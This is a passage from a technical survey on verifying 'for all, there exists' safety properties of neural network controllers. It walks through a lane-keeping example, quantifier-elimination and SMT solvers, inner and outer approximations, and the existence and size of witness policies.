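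- If it lies strictly between bounds, return the midpoint of the nearest bound on each side.
- If there are only upper bounds, return the smallest minus 1, and if there are only lower bounds, the largest plus 1.
- If there are no bounds at all, return 0.

In the endless run above, the number −0.9 equals the upper bound 0.5 − g(x), so the rule returns 0.5 − g(x). This expression rescues every offset with −0.5 ≤ g(x) ≤ 1.5, including the whole sequence that kept the loop busy. The next candidate might be x = −1, rescued by u = 0.7. This number lies strictly between the bounds −0.5 − g(x), which is 0.5 here, and 1. Their midpoint is the expression 0.25 − ½·g(x), and it works whenever −1.5 ≤ g(x) ≤ 0.5. No candidates remain, so two expressions prove the property. (For this purpose, the formula treats ReLU(x) as a variable that the opponent fixes together with x, so the expression for u may contain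 it.)

The loop must now stop because a formula contains finitely many bounds, so the rule can return only finitely many expressions. Each round adds a new one, since the new candidate defeats all the earlier expressions. The lane example has two lower and two upper bounds, so the rule can return at most four bounds and four midpoints. In a larger network, u passes through hidden layers and its bounds depend on which ReLUs are active. Each activation pattern may contribute its own expressions, so the worst case is still exponential in the number of ReLUs.

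Komuravelli, Gurfinkel and Chaki introduced a closely related method, model-based projection, for checking recursive programs. It keeps the condition on x under which the chosen expression works, such as −0.5 ≤ g(x) ≤ 1.5. This condition is one piece of what full elimination would compute. A solver can collect these pieces one by one and stop once they are enough to answer the question, often long before it has them all.

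### Solvers for any number of quantifiers

General-purpose solvers extend these ideas to longer formulas, such as ∀x ∃u ∀w ∃u′ for two steps of driving with a gust in between. They rely on SMT solvers, which find values that satisfy a quantifier-free formula or show that none exist.

Bjørner and Janota's procedure, part of the solver Z3, plays the game one move at a time. The two players choose values in turn until one has lost. The loser then goes back to an earlier move and records a constraint that rules out the losing part of the game. The solver cvc5 and its predecessor CVC4 use counterexample-guided instantiation, a method by Reynolds and colleagues. It replaces a "for all" statement with a growing list of instances, using a counterexample to choose each new one. In nested formulas, it starts with the innermost quantifier.

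In Farzan and Kincaid's solver SimSat, the players propose plans for the entire game. A plan is a tree that gives a player a finite list of expressions to choose from at each turn. In the lane example, the defender's list might be {0.5 − g(x), 0.25 − ½·g(x)}. To test this plan, SimSat replaces "there exists u" with "the first expression works or the second one does". Only "for all" quantifiers remain, so one call to an SMT solver can decide whether the plan wins.

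If a player's plan doesn't win, the SMT solver returns numbers with which the opponent beats it. SimSat turns these into expressions, working backwards from the last quantifier, and adds them to the opponent's plan. Then the players swap roles. The plans keep growing, and since term selection limits the possible expressions, one player eventually has a winning plan. The drawback of considering more at once is that SimSat has to solve larger formulas than Z3 does.

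A winning menu is not yet a witness function, because it doesn't specify which expression to use when. Murphy and Kincaid (2024), in *Quantified Linear Arithmetic Satisfiability via Fine-Grained Strategy Improvement*, show how to find the missing conditions. They write down rules for when each branch of the plan loses, hand the rules to an existing solver for such systems, and use its solution to decide between the branches. For the lane example, one possible result is:

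if g(x) ≥ −0.5, then u = 0.5 − g(x), otherwise u = 0.25 − ½·g(x).

This function is piecewise linear but discontinuous, since at g(x) = −0.5 the first expression gives 1 and the second gives 0.5. A ReLU network therefore can't compute it exactly, though it could if the function were continuous. An exact solver can return a discontinuous controller like this one.

Not every solver provides such a function. According to Murphy and Kincaid, Z3's procedure does not produce the expressions behind its moves, and the methods in cvc5 and YicesQS (a solver based on work by Bonacina and colleagues) do not produce winning strategies. An engineer who only wants to know whether a safe correction always exists can use any of these solvers, but one who wants the steering rule needs a solver like SimSat.

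### How large are the formulas they solve?

Farzan and Kincaid tested their solver, SimSat, on 391 industrial formulas and 2,030 random ones, with a limit of 300 seconds each. All the solvers they tried handled the 247 industrial formulas of the form ∃∀ in less than 0.01 seconds on average. SimSat and Z3 also solved all 144 of the form ∃∀∃, averaging 1 second and 0.02 seconds respectively, while CVC4 solved 119. The random formulas were harder, with SimSat solving 93% of them, Z3 86% and CVC4 71%. SimSat solved as many random formulas with a limit of about 5.3 seconds as Z3 did with 300.

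Eight years later, Murphy and Kincaid ran newer versions of the solvers on 5,286 formulas with a five-minute limit. Every solver finished its easiest 4,200 formulas in under a second each. The solvers ranked differently on the 2,419 formulas over the real numbers, which are the ones relevant to networks, than on the whole collection.

| Solver | Returns a strategy? | Solved over the reals (of 2,419) | Solved in total (of 5,286) |
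|---|---|---|---|
| YicesQS | No | 2,419 | 4,661 |
| SimSat (best version) | Yes | 2,214 | 5,025 |
| Z3 | No | 2,135 | 4,861 |
| cvc5 | No | 1,907 | 4,741 |

YicesQS solved every formula over the reals but did poorly on those over the integers. No solver was best at everything, and all but 17 of the formulas were solved by at least one of them.

These results are weak evidence about neural networks. The formulas come mostly from program analysis and random generators, and neither paper describes any of them as coming from a network. Published runs of these solvers on alternating properties of trained networks seem to be rare or nonexistent. Size alone suggests the task would be difficult. Farzan and Kincaid plot their results for formulas of up to 3,000 nodes, where a node is a variable, constant or operation. A single ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, each adding at least one node,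 and 300 ReLUs, each adding an "or".

The way a formula is written also affects whether a solver can handle it. SimSat's best version first narrows the scope of each quantifier as far as possible. Z3, which moves all quantifiers to the front, struggled on formulas where this step added switches between ∃ and ∀. Network formulas can also gain a switch. The question of whether a universal trigger exists has the form ∃t ∀x. Quantifying the hidden neurons with ∃ turns this into ∃∀∃, while quantifying them with ∀ keeps it ∃∀. The two versions are equivalent, but a solver restricted to ∃∀, like the one Dutertre built for Yices, can accept only the second.

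One could also keep the loop but replace its SMT solver with a neural network verifier, which handles thousands of weights far better. The loop's checking step is already the kind of query that verifiers accept. But a verifier returns numbers, so without some form of term selection, the loop might run forever.

### Nonlinear functions

Term selection depends on solving each inequality for u, which is easy when everything is linear but generally impossible for a network with sigmoid activations or a vehicle model with sines and cosines. Deciding such formulas exactly may also be impossible. Sigmoids involve exponentials, and as the previous section noted, it is not known whether an algorithm can decide all formulas with exponentials. No algorithm can decide all formulas with multiplication and sines of unbounded variables. These formulas can use the zeros of the sine function to pick out the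 integers, and no algorithm can decide all statements about adding and multiplying integers.

δ-decision procedures avoid these obstacles by restricting variables to bounded ranges and allowing a small error on one side. Given a formula and a tolerance δ > 0, such a procedure returns either "false" or "δ-true". "False" is exact. "δ-true" means that the formula becomes true if we loosen every inequality by δ. If a formula is false but its loosened version is true, both answers count as correct, so the procedure never has to settle a tie between two numbers that are almost equal.

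Soonho Kong, Armando Solar-Lezama and Sicun Gao developed a δ-decision procedure for exists-forall problems, which the solver dReal implements. The procedure is a counterexample-guided loop that works with boxes of candidates instead of single points. For ∃x ∀u, it looks for a u for which candidates in the current box fail, removes the parts of the box that this u rules out, and splits the box when it can't shrink it further. Rounding errors could produce a u for which a candidate only seems to fail, and the loop would then discard good candidates or never finish. To prevent this, the procedure searches for a u for which the candidate fails by some margin ε and keeps the numerical error below ε, so any u it finds is a real counterexample.

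To prove the steering property this way, we give the procedure the negation, ∃x ∀u: |g(x) + u| > goal. An answer of "false" proves the property. Suppose the goal is 0.6 and δ is 0.05. Even at the worst offset, x = 1, the correction u = −1 leaves an offset of only 0.5. The loosened negation requires more than 0.55, so it is false too, and the procedure must return "false". With the original goal of 0.5, the procedure may return "δ-true" however small we make δ, with x = 1 as an apparent counterexample, because every correction there leaves an offset of at least 0.5, which is more than 0.5 − δ. In general, "δ-true" means that either the property is false or it holds with a margin of less than δ.

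This may not matter to an engineer, since a controller that meets its goal with no margin is hardly safe in a real car. A more serious limitation is that dReal handles only exists-forall formulas, as Goubault and colleagues point out. It can therefore address one step of steering but not two steps with a gust in between. It also does not compute the set of all states from which a safe action exists, though it can check a proposed set.

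## When can bounds give the answer without exact solving?

The bounds that make ordinary verifiers fast can also settle many alternating properties, but a bound that is safe for "for all" can give wrong answers for "there exists". A verifier can avoid this by fixing the action in each region, which leaves only "for all", or by computing outputs that the defender can certainly reach.

### Why ordinary bounds fail for "there exists"

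Bound propagation produces an outer approximation, a set containing every output the network can give on a region and usually some it can't. An unsafe value in this set may therefore be a false alarm, as *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains. A false alarm slows verification, but it never leads the verifier to prove a false universal property.

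With "there exists", the surplus outputs can lead to false proofs. In the lane example, the tighter goal of 0.4 fails at x = 1 because the best correction, u = −1, leaves an offset of 0.5. Over the region [−1, 1], straight lines bound ReLU(x) between 0 and (x + 1)/2, so at x = 1 they allow any value from 0 to 1, although the true value is 1. With u = −1, the loosened model therefore allows any next offset from 0 to 0.5, including 0.3, which would meet the goal. A solver that can choose both the correction and an output from the enlarged set will find a suitable pair for every offset and so "prove" a false property.

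The sound version requires some correction for which every output in the enlarged set, including the surplus outputs, meets the goal. Outer approximations can also refute the property. For offsets in [0.95, 1] and all allowed corrections, the next offset is at least 1.425 − 1 = 0.425, so no correction meets the goal of 0.4.

Sampling has a similar problem, because a finite sample may miss the only good correction or the only bad offset. Goubault and Putot (2023) point out in *Guaranteed approximations of arbitrarily quantified reachability problems* that the result is in general neither an inner nor an outer approximation.

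### One fixed action for each region

If one correction works for a whole region of offsets, an ordinary verifier can confirm it, since only x still varies. Three such checks prove the original lane property, with the goal of 0.5:

| Offsets x | Correction u | Next offset |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 0] | 0.5 | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| [0, 2/3] | −0.5 | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| [2/3, 1] | −1 | [0, 0.5] |

The three rows also define a witness function that is constant on each region. To find such a function automatically, a program can start with the whole region, propose an action, and use the verifier to check it. If the check fails, the program tries another action or splits the region. The proposals can come from random search or a trained policy, and a bad one wastes a check but cannot produce a false proof.

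A program can keep u as a variable in the bounds instead of guessing its value. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) does this for safe sets made of grid cells. For each box of states, it bounds every coordinate of the next state by linear expressions in u. The points where these expressions cross grid lines divide the control range into pieces. The test result is the same throughout each piece, so one test per piece finds every action that the bounds can certify for the whole box. In the lane example, offsets in [2/3, 1] lead to next offsets in [1 + u, 1.5 + u]. Both ends meet the goal only if u is between −1.5 and −1, and −1 is the only allowed value in that range.

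This method needs many regions when the goal is narrow. The offset without steering, g(x) = x + ½·ReLU(x), varies over an interval of width 2.5. A fixed correction only shifts this interval, so a goal of width 1 needs at least three regions. If the steering range were [−1.5, 1.5], a goal of |N(x, u)| ≤ 0.05 would be achievable but would take 25 regions. A goal of exactly zero would also be achievable, with u = −g(x), but could not be proved with a finite number of fixed corrections. Adding state variables also multiplies the number of regions, since cutting each of six ranges into ten parts gives a million boxes.

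### Bounding from the inside

An inner approximation contains only values that are certainly reachable, which is what "there exists" requires. *Robust under-approximations and application to reachability* (Goubault and Putot, 2020) gives a formula for computing one when the quantifiers are ∀∃.

Let f(w, u) be a continuously differentiable function with a single number as output. The opponent picks w from a box W, and the defender then picks u from a box U. The robust range R is the set of values that the defender can hit exactly, whatever the opponent does:

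R = {z : ∀w ∈ W ∃u ∈ U: f(w, u) = z}.

The formula needs the value c of f at the centre of the two boxes and the radius (half the width) of each variable's range. It also needs lower and upper bounds on the size of the slope of f in each variable. From these we compute four numbers:

- D⁻, the defender's guaranteed reach: for each variable in u, multiply the smallest slope by the radius, then add the results
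- D⁺, the defender's greatest possible reach: the same sum with the largest slopes
- P⁻, the opponent's guaranteed push: the sum for the variables in w, with the smallest slopes
- P⁺, the opponent's greatest possible push: the sum for w with the largest slopes

The theorem then states that

[c − D⁻ + P⁺, c + D⁻ − P⁺] ⊆ R ⊆ [c − D⁺ + P⁻, c + D⁺ − P⁻],

where an interval is empty if its lower end exceeds its upper end. The defender's freedom widens the interval and the opponent's freedom shrinks it. To be safe, the inner approximation assumes a weak defender and a strong opponent, while the outer approximation assumes the reverse.

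One of Goubault and Putot's examples is f(w, u) = u² − 2w, with both variables in [2, 3]. The centre value is 1.25 and both radii are 0.5. The slope in u lies between 4 and 6, so D⁻ = 2 and D⁺ = 3. The slope in w always has size 2, so both pushes are 1. The inner approximation is [0.25, 2.25] and the outer one is [−0.75, 3.25]. The exact answer, [0, 3], lies between them.

The formula uses only ordinary outer bounds on values and slopes, which existing tools can compute. Loose bounds and rounding errors make the inner approximation smaller but never wrong, as long as the tools round outwards.

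The theorem is about reaching an exact value, but the lane property only requires a value in the goal interval G. Goubault and colleagues therefore add a variable z, which the defender chooses from G. Since f(x, u) lies in G exactly when f(x, u) − z = 0 for some z in G, checking the property means checking whether zero is in the robust range of f(x, u) − z.

In the lane example, this function is g(x) + u − z, with z in [−0.5, 0.5]. Its value at the centre is 0. The variables u and z both have slopes of size 1, and their radii are 1 and 0.5 respectively, so the defender's guaranteed reach is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The slope in x is at most 1.5 and the radius is 1, so the opponent's greatest push is also 1.5. The two cancel, leaving the inner approximation [0, 0]. This interval contains zero, which proves the property for the whole region without splitting.

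With the tighter goal, the defender's reach falls to 1.4 and the inner approximation is empty. The outer approximation is [−0.4, 0.4], which still contains zero, so the formula is inconclusive until we split the region.

### The same argument for ReLU networks

The theorem assumes a differentiable function, so Goubault and Putot's lecture notes, *Inner- and outer-approximation of general quantified expressions*, cover only neural networks with differentiable activation functions. The lane model contains a ReLU, which is not differentiable at zero, but we can prove the lane property from continuity alone.

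Fix an offset x and move u steadily from −1 to 1. The output changes continuously, so by the intermediate value theorem it takes every value between its starting and final values. It must therefore meet the goal at some point if these two conditions hold:

- ∀x: N(x, −1) ≤ 0.5
- ∀x: N(x, 1) ≥ −0.5

If the output at u = −1 is already in the goal, u = −1 works. Otherwise the output is below −0.5 at u = −1 and at least −0.5 at u = 1, so by continuity it equals −0.5 for some u between −1 and 1. This argument requires the output to be at most 0.5 at u = −1 and at least −0.5 at u = 1 for every x. An ordinary verifier can check both conditions because they are universal properties. Both hold in the lane example, where g(x) − 1 is at most 0.5 and g(x) + 1 is at least 0. The same argument works for any continuous network with one output and an interval as its goal. It doesn't use slopes, and any two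 allowed corrections can replace −1 and 1.

The slope formula also applies to ReLU networks if we bound the signed slope over all linear pieces and set the guaranteed reach to zero whenever the sign can change. For example, a ReLU network can compute f(u) = |u| on [−1, 1]. Both linear pieces have slopes of size 1, so the original formula would give the inner approximation [−1, 1], but the function is never negative. A continuously differentiable function can't cause this error, because its slope must pass through zero to go from −1 to 1, which would make the guaranteed reach zero. The slopes never change sign in the lane example, so the calculation above is valid.

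### Goals with several outputs

A controller usually has to keep several quantities within limits at once, such as a car's offset and heading. Outer approximations of the separate outputs combine into a box that contains all joint outputs, but a box built from inner approximations can include joint outputs that are impossible. For example, if both outputs equal u, which ranges over [−1, 1], each can take any value in that interval, but the pair (1, −1) is impossible because it would require two different values of u.

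Goubault and Putot solve this by assigning each of the defender's variables to one output. The defender controls the variable in the inner approximation for that output, and the opponent controls it in the approximations for all other outputs. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the defender's separate choices can be made at the same time. For one function with two inputs and two outputs, the separate inner approximations are both [−0.68, 0.68], and the method proves that every pair in the slightly smaller square [−0.64, 0.64]² is reachable. Swapping the two inputs in the assignment makes the result empty. If there are more outputs than variables to assign, the result is always empty or has zero width in some direction.

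### Longer chains of quantifiers

Their 2023 paper extends the formula to any number of alternations. The extended formula processes the quantifiers from last to first, widening the interval for each ∃ and shrinking it for each ∀. If the interval becomes empty at any step, the final approximation is empty, even if an ∃ earlier in the formula could have widened it again.

This rule accounts for the order of the moves. Suppose the offset lies in [−0.5, 0.5] and a gust w adds up to 0.6 in either direction. If the driver steers after the gust, the order is ∀x ∀w ∃u ∃z. The last two quantifiers give a radius of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, the gust reduces it to 0.9, and the offset, which can push by at most 0.75, reduces it to 0.15, so the property holds. If the driver steers before the gust, the order is ∀x ∃u ∀w ∃z. The goal gives a radius of 0.5 and the gust takes away 0.6, so the interval is empty. No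 correction made in advance can help, because the gust varies over a range of 1.2 and the goal is only 1 wide.

For linear functions with one output, the formula is exact. Goubault and Putot solved a random linear problem with 2,000 variables and 1,000 quantifier alternations in 28 seconds. They took 149 seconds on a nonlinear problem with 104 variables and 51 alternations, which involved steering a simple car for 50 steps under disturbances. Sampling was too slow to check the accuracy of the nonlinear result.

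The method was compared with exact quantifier elimination in Mathematica on a smaller version of the car problem. The task was to find which positions the car can reach within half a second despite a disturbance. For the car's first coordinate, elimination gave [−0.1, 0.595], while the new method gave an inner approximation of [−0.095, 0.590] and an outer approximation of [−0.1, 0.605]. Mathematica took about 25 seconds for this coordinate and timed out when computing both coordinates and the heading together.

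### Paving the set of safe states

An engineer may want to know which states have a safe action, rather than only whether all of them do. The 2026 algorithm by Goubault and colleagues answers this question for any pattern of quantifiers by covering the state space with boxes. It takes one box at a time and applies these rules:

1. If an inner approximation proves that every state in the box has the property, mark the box "inside".
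2. If an outer approximation proves that no state in the box has it, mark the box "outside".
3. If the box is already narrower than a chosen width ε, mark it "undecided".
4. Otherwise, cut the box in half and put both halves back in the queue.

The inside boxes form an inner approximation of the set of safe states, and adding the undecided boxes gives an outer approximation. A single outside box is enough to show that not all states are safe, but proving that they all are requires every box to be inside.

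On the lane example with the goal of 0.4, the algorithm first cuts [−1, 1] at zero and marks [−1, 0] as inside. It keeps halving the right-hand part, and after five cuts in total it marks [15/16, 1] as outside, which refutes the property. The true boundary is at 14/15. Repeated halving never cuts exactly there, so some box around it always remains undecided.

Halving the boxes of states does not always tighten the bounds enough, because wide ranges for the quantified variables also loosen them. But the algorithm can't always split the range of a "there exists" variable and check each piece separately. For example, for every x in [−1, 1] there is a y in [−1, 1] with x + y = 0, but neither [−1, 0] nor [0, 1] contains such a y for every x. The algorithm therefore tries fixing the defender's variable at the midpoint of each piece of its range. This leaves only "for all" quantifiers, whose ranges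 the algorithm can split without losing accuracy. When the defender moves after seeing the state, this means choosing one fixed action for each box of states.

The authors tested a prototype on small problems from control and robotics, running on a laptop processor.

| Problem | Unknowns | Quantifiers | Time | Undecided share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings that stabilise a controller | 2 | ∃ | 25 ms | 1.3% |
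| Positions and headings a car can reach | 3, one at a time | ∃∀∃ | 1.3 to 22 ms | 1.5% to 24% |
| Points that avoid a circling object | 2 | ∀ | 25 s | 6.0% |
| The same, with boxes ten times narrower | 2 | ∀ | 3,100 s | 0.4% |
| Points that avoid a moving robot arm | 2 | ∀ | 5.3 s | 9.2% |
| The same, with boxes ten times narrower | 2 | ∀ | 291 s | 0.8% |

A version of the first problem with an uncertain system has the form ∀∃ and took about as long as the simpler version. The midpoint technique was essential for the robot arm. When the algorithm split only the boxes of points, it left 93% of the area undecided.

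None of the test functions was a neural network, and no paving covered more than two unknowns at once. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, so these results do not show that the algorithm would work for a network with five inputs, such as those in ACAS Xu. Quantified variables are less of an obstacle when the formula can handle them without splitting their ranges, as in the problem with 2,000 variables, but splitting those ranges brings back the exponential growth.

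### Inner approximations for neural controllers

*RINO* (Goubault and Putot, 2022) presents a tool from the same group that applies inner approximations to neural networks. The tool analyses a physical system controlled by a network with sigmoid or tanh activations, and computes inner and outer approximations of the states the system can reach. Goubault and Putot left ReLU networks to future work, expecting the kinks in ReLU functions to make the bounds looser.

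RINO's analyses of standard benchmarks with two to six state variables took between 0.1 and 35 seconds. Of the controllers whose sizes are reported, most had three layers of 20 neurons, and the largest had two layers of 200. RINO was about as precise as Verisig 2.0, an earlier tool that computes only outer approximations, and 39 to 501 times faster.

In one benchmark, a safety rule required a coordinate never to exceed 1. The outer approximation exceeded this limit, which could have been a false alarm, but the inner approximation exceeded it too, proving that some starting state breaks the rule. Such proofs aren't always available, because for several systems the inner approximation was empty for some or all coordinates, even where the outer one was tight.

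RINO can also compute which states remain reachable whatever a disturbance does, which is a ∀∃ question. In the published experiments with neural controllers, however, it computes only which states the system can reach from some starting state. These experiments show that inner approximations are feasible for systems containing small networks, but they don't test alternating properties.

### Properties that are only just true

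Splitting works because bounds tighten as boxes shrink. For the bound propagation methods in *Verified SHAP* (2026), the lower and upper bounds are equal when the box is a single point. If every state has an action that meets the goal with some margin, bounds on a small enough box around the state can prove that the action works throughout that box. As with the counterexample-guided loop, this margin ensures that the search will finish if it tries enough actions.

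Without a margin, the search may never reach an answer. In the lane example with the original goal of 0.5, only u = −1 works at x = 1, and it leaves an offset of exactly 0.5. The midpoint technique never tries u = −1, because the midpoint of a piece of [−1, 1] always lies strictly inside the range. If it tries −0.999, the next offset is 0.501, and the check fails. The algorithm can't mark the box as outside either, since the property is true. So it keeps halving the box that contains x = 1 until it reaches the width limit and stops without an answer.

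The slope formula proves this property in exact arithmetic, but only because the defender's reach and the opponent's push are both exactly 1.5. A computer that rounds outwards could get a reach slightly below 1.5 and a push slightly above it, which would make the inner approximation empty. Halving the box doesn't help, because the reach and the push are still equal at x = 1.

Stefan Ratschan's *Efficient Solving of Quantified Inequality Constraints over the Real Numbers* (2006) explains that no splitting method can always finish on nonlinear formulas, because they are undecidable in general. It therefore considers termination only for formulas whose "degree of truth" is not zero. In the lane example, this degree is the margin left at the worst offset after the best correction. It is 0.1 for a goal of 0.6, zero for 0.5 and −0.1 for 0.4, so only the goal of 0.5 is excluded. *Efficient Solution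 of a Class of Quantified Constraints with Quantifier Prefix Exists-Forall* (2013) similarly proves that a method for ∃∀ formulas terminates if some solution satisfies the inequalities with a margin.

Goals that require exact equality can cause the same problem. If the safe states form only a curve in the plane, no box fits inside the set, and Goubault and colleagues note that their inner approximation will generally be empty. They suggest combining their method with a small relaxation of the constraints, as in δ-decision procedures. Exact methods are another option for ReLU networks because they can decide even the borderline cases. A program could use bounds for most of the region and pass only the undecided boxes to an exact solver. The solver would have fewer cases to consider because the inputs to many ReLUs keep the same sign throughout a small box.

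## Can a witness function be produced, and what does checking it prove?

The witness function that proved the lane property in the previous section consisted of three fixed corrections. A neural policy π that maps each state x to an action can also be a witness function. Replacing u with π(x) removes "there exists" and leaves a universal property that an ordinary verifier can check. If the check succeeds, the alternating property is true, regardless of how the policy was found. But some true properties have no continuous witness, and others probably have none small enough to write down.

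### Replacing "there exists" with a function

To prove ∀x ∃u: φ(x, u), it is enough to prove

∀x: φ(x, π(x)),

because π(x) is then a suitable u for every x. If the model N and the policy π are both ReLU networks, so is N(x, π(x)). The model needs x as well as π(x), and x can pass through the policy's layers unchanged, just as linear terms do in the lane model. *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (2025) notes that such combinations take only polynomial time to build. The combined network is roughly as large as the model and the policy together.

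The policy must also stay within the allowed range of actions. For the range [−1, 1], two extra ReLUs can guarantee this:

clip(z) = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1.

This function returns z between −1 and 1, and the nearer end of the range otherwise.

In the lane example, the policy π(x) = −x passes the check. The policy π(x) = −ReLU(x) fails because it corrects only drift to the right. For positive x, the next offset is ½x, which meets the goal. At x = −0.75, however, the policy does not steer, so the next offset is still −0.75. The verifier returns this counterexample, but a failed check rules out only the witness function tested. The steering property is still true, since u = 0.75 would have brought the vehicle back to the middle.

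A witness function that works for only some offsets can still be useful. The policy −ReLU(x) works for every offset from −0.5 to 1, and the fixed correction u = 0.5 works for the remaining offsets, so checking each on its own region proves the property.

The same trick helps in proofs about software. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) is about VeRAPAk, a neural network verifier that splits regions into smaller ones. Part of the proof shows that every new region lies inside some region from the previous list. When the automated prover had to search for this parent region, it became extremely slow or timed out. With each region's parent stored alongside it, the prover only had to check that the parent contained the region.

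### Witnesses that have to jump

Every true ∀x ∃u property in linear real arithmetic has a piecewise linear witness, which quantifier elimination can produce. For polynomial conditions, *Quantified Linear and Polynomial Arithmetic Satisfiability via Template-based Skolemization* (Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues, 2024) uses a 1988 theorem by Scowcroft to show that witnesses are piecewise continuous. In both settings, the witness may be discontinuous where pieces meet.

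Suppose a vehicle is heading for an obstacle. Let x be its sideways offset from the obstacle and u its sideways movement, both in [−1, 1]. The vehicle must end up at least 1 away:

∀x ∃u: |x + u| ≥ 1.

This is true, since the vehicle can move right if x ≥ 0 and left otherwise. For x > 0, the movement u must lie between 1 − x and 1. For x < 0, it must lie between −1 and −1 − x. So u must approach 1 as x approaches zero from the right and −1 as x approaches zero from the left, which means every witness jumps by 2 at x = 0.

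A policy whose output is the continuous output of a ReLU network therefore cannot be a witness. The same is true of tanh networks, which are also continuous, as *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) points out.

Every continuous policy fails this goal by a wide margin, because from some offset it steers the vehicle into the exact centre of the obstacle. For any continuous π with values in [−1, 1], the sum x + π(x) is at most 0 at x = −1 and at least 0 at x = 1, so it must equal 0 somewhere in between. Continuous policies therefore still fail if the goal is relaxed to |x + u| ≥ 0.01, even though the best action at each offset then meets the goal with a margin of at least 0.99. Such a margin can make counterexample loops and splitting methods finish, but it doesn't guarantee that a continuous witness exists.

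Random tests can easily miss such a failure. The policy clip(999x) fails only when |x| < 0.001, or for one offset in a thousand. Some theory about neural policies excludes such points. For example, *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk--Reward Optimization* (2026) assumes that the system almost surely avoids the points where the optimal policy jumps. That assumption is reasonable when the goal is a good average result, but a universal property has to hold at those points too.

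### Policies that can jump

One remedy is to let a network propose several actions, score each one, and execute the highest-scoring one. *Policy Optimization in Hybrid Discrete-Continuous Action Spaces via Mixed Gradients* (2026) trains policies of this kind, with one network scoring the options and another proposing a continuous action for each. In the obstacle example, the actions 1 and −1 with the scores x and −x are enough. The actions and scores are continuous, and the only discontinuity is in which action is chosen.

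A verifier can check such a policy one candidate at a time, proving for each candidate πᵢ that φ(x, πᵢ(x)) holds wherever πᵢ has the highest score or ties for it. In the example, the candidates tie at x = 0, where both actions work. The 2026 policies choose a candidate at random during training, with probabilities that depend on the scores. If every candidate has some chance of being picked, a worst-case guarantee would require all of them to be safe in every state, so the deployed policy should take the one with the highest score.

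Proving the alternating property does not require the scores. It is enough to show that for every x, at least one of the candidates π₁(x), …, πₖ(x) works. This is a universal property with an "or" inside, and a counterexample is a state where all the candidates fail. At run time, the controller can try each candidate on the model and use one that meets the goal.

Another idea is to learn the whole set of good actions. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) trains a network that takes the state and an extra input z, and should produce every feasible action as z varies. A second policy then picks the best of these. A verifier could check that every z gives a safe action. In the obstacle example, however, a continuous network must fail, because fixing any one z gives a continuous policy. A condition such as r(x, u) ≥ 0, with r a network,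 can describe sets of actions that change abruptly, but someone then has to prove that the set is never empty, which is another ∀x ∃u question.

A controller can also query an SMT solver for a suitable action at every step. This handles jumps, but it proves nothing in advance about states the controller has not yet reached. *Predictable and Performant Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories via Functional Synthesis* (2024) instead computes a witness function beforehand, so the controller needs no solver while running and the same input always produces the same action.

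### How large a witness may have to be

Suppose that every true safe-action property had a witness network of polynomial size, counting the digits of its weights. We could then decide such a property by asking:

Is there a short π such that, for every x, φ(x, π(x)) holds?

Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level, some true properties have no witness network of polynomial size. The question of whether such a network exists is in Σ₂, because it is enough to consider values of x that are short fractions, as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves for regions defined by linear inequalities. If every true property had such a network, this question would always have the same answer as the safe-action question, which is Π₂-complete. All of Π₂ would then be contained in Σ₂, and the hierarchy would collapse.

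Jumps in the witness function do not cause this difficulty. In the construction that showed the safe-action question to be Π₂-complete, an opponent who picks a number between 0.4 and 0.6 loses whatever the defender does. The defender can use these gaps to change gradually from one answer to another, so every true property of this kind has a continuous witness. Allowing policies that jump doesn't help, because the argument applies to any policy that a computer can evaluate quickly.

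Logicians knew of a parallel result for formulas whose variables are only true or false. *What's hard about Boolean Functional Synthesis?* (Akshay, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) considers a formula whose inputs describe a graph and a number k, and whose outputs mark some of the graph's vertices. The formula is true if exactly k vertices are marked and every two of them share an edge. Such a group is called a clique, and deciding whether a graph contains one of a given size is NP-complete.

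Here, a Skolem function only has to give a correct output when the graph has a clique of size k. Substituting its output into the formula therefore shows whether the graph has such a clique. If Skolem functions always had polynomial size, polynomial-size circuits could solve every problem in NP, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level by a theorem of Karp and Lipton. Under a stronger assumption about how hard 3SAT is, some Skolem functions must have exponential size.

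*A Normal Form Characterization for Efficient Boolean Skolem Function Synthesis* (Shah, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) gives a more familiar example. The input is a whole number, and the outputs are two whole numbers other than 1 whose product is the input. The formula is small because multiplication is easy to check, but its Skolem function would have to factor integers, and nobody knows whether small circuits can do that.

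For formulas about integers, the lower bound needs no unproved assumption. In *Presburger Functional Synthesis*, Akshay, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) build witnesses from four kinds of gate: linear functions, the maximum of two numbers, division with rounding, and a gate that outputs one number if another is zero, and zero otherwise. They show that circuits of exponential size are always enough and that some formulas require them. Linear functions and maxima are also the building blocks of ReLU networks, but the result doesn't settle the question for networks, because their inputs are real numbers.

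Witnesses can stay small when there are few possible actions. *Skolem Functions for Factored Formulas* (John, Shah and colleagues, 2015) shows that if the output is a single bit, the formula itself provides a witness. This witness evaluates the formula with the bit set to 1, then outputs 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. For m output bits, *The Limitations and Power of NP-Oracle-Based Functional Synthesis Techniques* (2025) gives a construction whose size grows exponentially with m but linearly with the size of the formula. Similarly, a controller that chooses between eight fixed manoeuvres can try all eight on its model, however many sensor readings it receives.

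### Getting a witness from a solver

Exact solvers such as SimSat can return discontinuous witness functions. Another tool, AE-VAL, proves a ∀∃ formula by splitting it into cases and finding conditions on the existential variables in each. These conditions may be inequalities, which don't specify an exact action. *Synthesis from Assume-Guarantee Contracts using Skolemized Proofs of Realizability* (2016) gives a method that turns them into exact values using maxima, minima and midpoints. If there are several existential variables, the method starts with the last one and substitutes the result into the conditions for the others.

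*An Instantiation-Based Approach for Solving Quantified Linear Arithmetic* (2015) obtains witnesses from a proof that no refuting point exists. The solver collects expressions t₁(x), t₂(x) and so on until at least one of them works for every x. For each x, the witness uses the first expression in the list that works. For the obstacle, the expressions 1 and −1 are enough, and the witness is "u = 1 if |x + 1| ≥ 1, otherwise u = −1".

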